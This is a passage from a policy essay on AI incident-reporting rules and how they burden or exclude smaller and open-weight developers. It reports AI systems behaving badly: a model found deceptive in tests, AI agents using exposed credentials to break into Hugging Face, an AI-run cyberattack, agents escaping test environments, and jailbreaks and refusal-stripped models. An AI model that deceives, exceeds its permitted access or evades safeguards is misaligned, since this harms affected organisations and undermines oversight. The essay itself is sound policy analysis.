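Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on 29 September that the American safety debate had become a way to hide some competitors' negligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic*. He wants monitoring, containment and continuous checks instead of a general slowdown. In October he blamed the recent incidents on poor design and supervision. If he is right, reports should be especially useful, because other companies can check their own test environments for the same mistakes. But OpenAI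 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found the model deceptive more often than its predecessor, and better supervision alone would not fix that.

Yann LeCun, then a leading researcher at Meta, came closer to attacking disclosure itself. In November 2025 Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get rules passed that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. His suspicion is a good reason to have outsiders check a company's report, as Hugging Face's evidence allowed them to do in July, but not to want fewer reports.

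### Who decides what is reportable

Gomez supports his case with two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognised three credit-rating firms without publishing criteria for others to join them. There were still only three 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez leaves out several firms that the Commission recognised in between, which had merged into the three by then. His second precedent is the exemption from European competition rules that carmakers obtained in 1985 by arguing that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

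The comparison to rating agencies fits the auditors in the White House accord, whom the companies would choose themselves, better than it fits incident reports. Still, the largest developers have considerable influence over what counts as reportable. The Frontier Model Forum's six members have argued for leaving near misses mostly to voluntary channels, and they issued the rating framework for cyber jailbreaks. The accord's signatories will meet to set further standards. Smaller developers can comment on the jailbreak framework, but the Forum decides what to do with those comments.

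However, legislators wrote the definitions in California and Europe, and three federal agencies defined a control incident. The largest companies can lobby over those definitions but do not control them. Gomez's concern would be more serious if officials adopted the companies' own standards for the reporting process Emil Michael is building.

Reporting standards could disadvantage companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that sells access over the internet can see when a customer gets past its safeguards, and might reasonably propose that developers report this by a deadline. An open-weight developer usually can't see what people do with their copies, so it would either miss the deadline or have to stop releasing models.

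### Warnings that reach only six companies

Gomez also asks who gets to participate in writing the rules. Who gets to participate is at least as important for warnings. When the Forum launched in 2023, it opened membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and support its work. A company that adapts someone else's model for hospitals would probably not qualify, even if members already know about a flaw in that model.

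The exclusion matters most for companies with weak safeguards. FAR.AI's tests showed that attacks that defeat one frontier model can fail against another, so a shared warning will be useless to some developers and urgent for others. A small company with few security staff is more likely to need the warning and less likely to find the flaw on its own.

Developers outside the Forum can miss warnings that its members share. By late May, seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI's agents had begun using credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed. OpenAI's staff may not have noticed this at the time. But even if they had shared everything they knew with the Forum's members, Hugging Face would not have been included because it was not a member.

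### Reports in the hands of rivals or governments

A report about a flaw can also damage the company that sends it. Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, which might reconsider a contract if they heard that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. A large developer can more easily absorb the loss of a few such customers. The Forum's agreement restricts how members use one another's information, but the Forum has not said who enforces this, so an outsider has little reason to rely on it.

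Developers outside the United States also worry about losing access to American models. In mid-June 2026, after the reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using that model and Mythos 5. Observer reports that Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone the same day and could not begin restoring access until 1 July. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, took this as proof that "a company or a country could just decide to turn off access one day".

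Frosst was talking about customers who depend on American models, but the episode also shows how severely a government can react to a flaw, so a Canadian or French company might hesitate to describe one to the NSA, an American intelligence agency. The case does not show favouritism towards big developers, since the government acted against one of the biggest. Other governments have commercial interests too. Canada plans to invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, so Cohere's competitors might be just as reluctant to report flaws to Ottawa.

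### What a report costs

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made the best-known argument about costs. He was responding to a law Amodei proposed on 30 November, which could require risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer used a new model to build the next one. Sacks said "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The quotation comes from an Axios story that Ya Libnan reposted.

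Sacks has a strong case against applying that whole list to every developer. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A smaller developer would presumably pay much less, but Anthropic's $200 million a year is a third of what the German retail group Schwarz has committed to Cohere's next funding round.

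California requires a short statement about an incident, which someone who already knows the facts could write in an afternoon. Finding out the facts takes more work. After its July disclosures, Anthropic extended its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts and found a fourth intrusion, from January. A small company would have fewer transcripts to search, but it would still need to buy or build the monitoring software.

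Legal advice is the other fixed cost. A company with one lawyer has to decide whether an event counts as deception under California's law, a question state officials have not publicly answered. Vague definitions therefore cost small companies proportionately more than large ones.

Existing rules already leave out many small companies:

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What smaller companies avoid |
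|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | With revenue of $500 million a year or less, the regular summaries of internal risk, but not incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Below that level, the duty to report serious incidents, unless the Commission designates the model |
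| Proposed US cyber rule | Organisations in 16 sectors | For most small businesses, the whole duty |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Everything, because the guidance is voluntary |

California's law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Training at that scale probably costs tens of millions of dollars, so these companies can afford to fill in the reporting form. A bank that customises a small model is far below the threshold. The objection that reporting costs too much is therefore weak against current reporting laws, though it would apply to a much broader duty.

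### Why not exempt them altogether?

Small companies' models can still cause serious harm. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, which are downloadable models that people have modified to stop them refusing dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, points out that the change does not make a model more capable. But a September report from Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January could appear in a downloadable one by early summer.

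Computing thresholds may miss some of these models. Mensch says Mistral trained its Large 4 model with a fraction of the computing power that some competitors used. As training becomes more efficient, a model could match last year's most dangerous system and still fall below the legal threshold.

An exemption also deprives other companies of useful information. Suppose a ten-person start-up's agent gets out of its test environment through a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. The flaw matters as much as it would if OpenAI had found it, but if the start-up quietly repairs only its own system, no other company learns about it.

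Several smaller companies have accepted some form of reporting. Cohere, Mistral, Hugging Face and Synthesia signed the Paris Call, according to the Prime Minister of Canada, but this is weak evidence because the text requires so little. Cohere, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also committed to signing the EU's code of practice, according to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*. This is stronger evidence because the code sets reporting deadlines, though they apply only to companies whose models are powerful enough.

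### A neutral recipient

Smaller developers would have less to fear from a recipient that neither competes with them nor controls their exports. Pilots, for example, report to NASA, which is neither their competitor nor their regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. A similar body could receive incident reports, although it would need more security and some legal protection for the reports.

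The funding of a body that receives reports could affect whether developers trust it. The American Conservative questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, because one of its funders was co-founded by someone who now works at Anthropic. This does not show that METR's work is biased, but a rival of Anthropic might not want to send METR a list of its own weaknesses. Public funding, or a compulsory fee that no company could withdraw in protest, would reduce the problem.

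A company in Paris or Toronto might still not see an American body as neutral. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and the EU's members set up common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) focuses instead on the definitions and recommends that governments and civil society join the standard-setting process that large AI companies proposed to the G7. Their participation would address Gomez's main complaint more directly than a new recipient for reports would.

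### Tiered duties and a short form

The law could place a few duties on every company and additional ones on those with the most capable models. Any company whose agent entered someone else's system would have to tell the owner promptly and file a short notice, which might take an hour. Only developers of the most capable models would also have to search their logs regularly, report near misses and pay for outside audits. The tiers should depend on what a model can do as well as on the company's revenue. Otherwise, a small developer with a dangerous model would have almost no duties.

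Such a law would also have to specify who reports. Cohere installs models inside its customers' own systems, where it cannot read their data. If a bank's AI agent makes an unauthorised payment, the bank has the logs and Cohere may never hear about it. The bank should therefore report the event and tell Cohere about any flaw in the model. The same division would suit open-weight models, whose developers could report what they find in their own tests but not what happens when other people run the models.

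A common form would save small companies much of the legal work. A company could use it to report what the system was, what it was supposed to do, what it did, when the company noticed, who was affected and whether the problem continues. The company would send the same form to every authority, and each would decide whether its own law covered the event. Companies would probably agree to this only if filing the form did not count as admitting a violation.

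### Warnings for companies outside the Forum

The Forum already plans to pilot sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies, so Cohere or Mistral might benefit well before a start-up does. It could reach more companies by alerting every registered developer when a certain kind of jailbreak is spreading and sending the full method only to those that can keep it secure.

Even the full jailbreak method would be of limited use to developers of open-weight models, because someone who wants dangerous answers from a downloaded model can remove its refusals instead. An early warning that models of a certain size are acquiring a dangerous ability would help much more, because the developer could test for that ability before release and could not recall the model afterwards. But to give that warning, a Forum member would have to reveal what its own unreleased model could do, and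 the recipient might be about to offer something similar for free.
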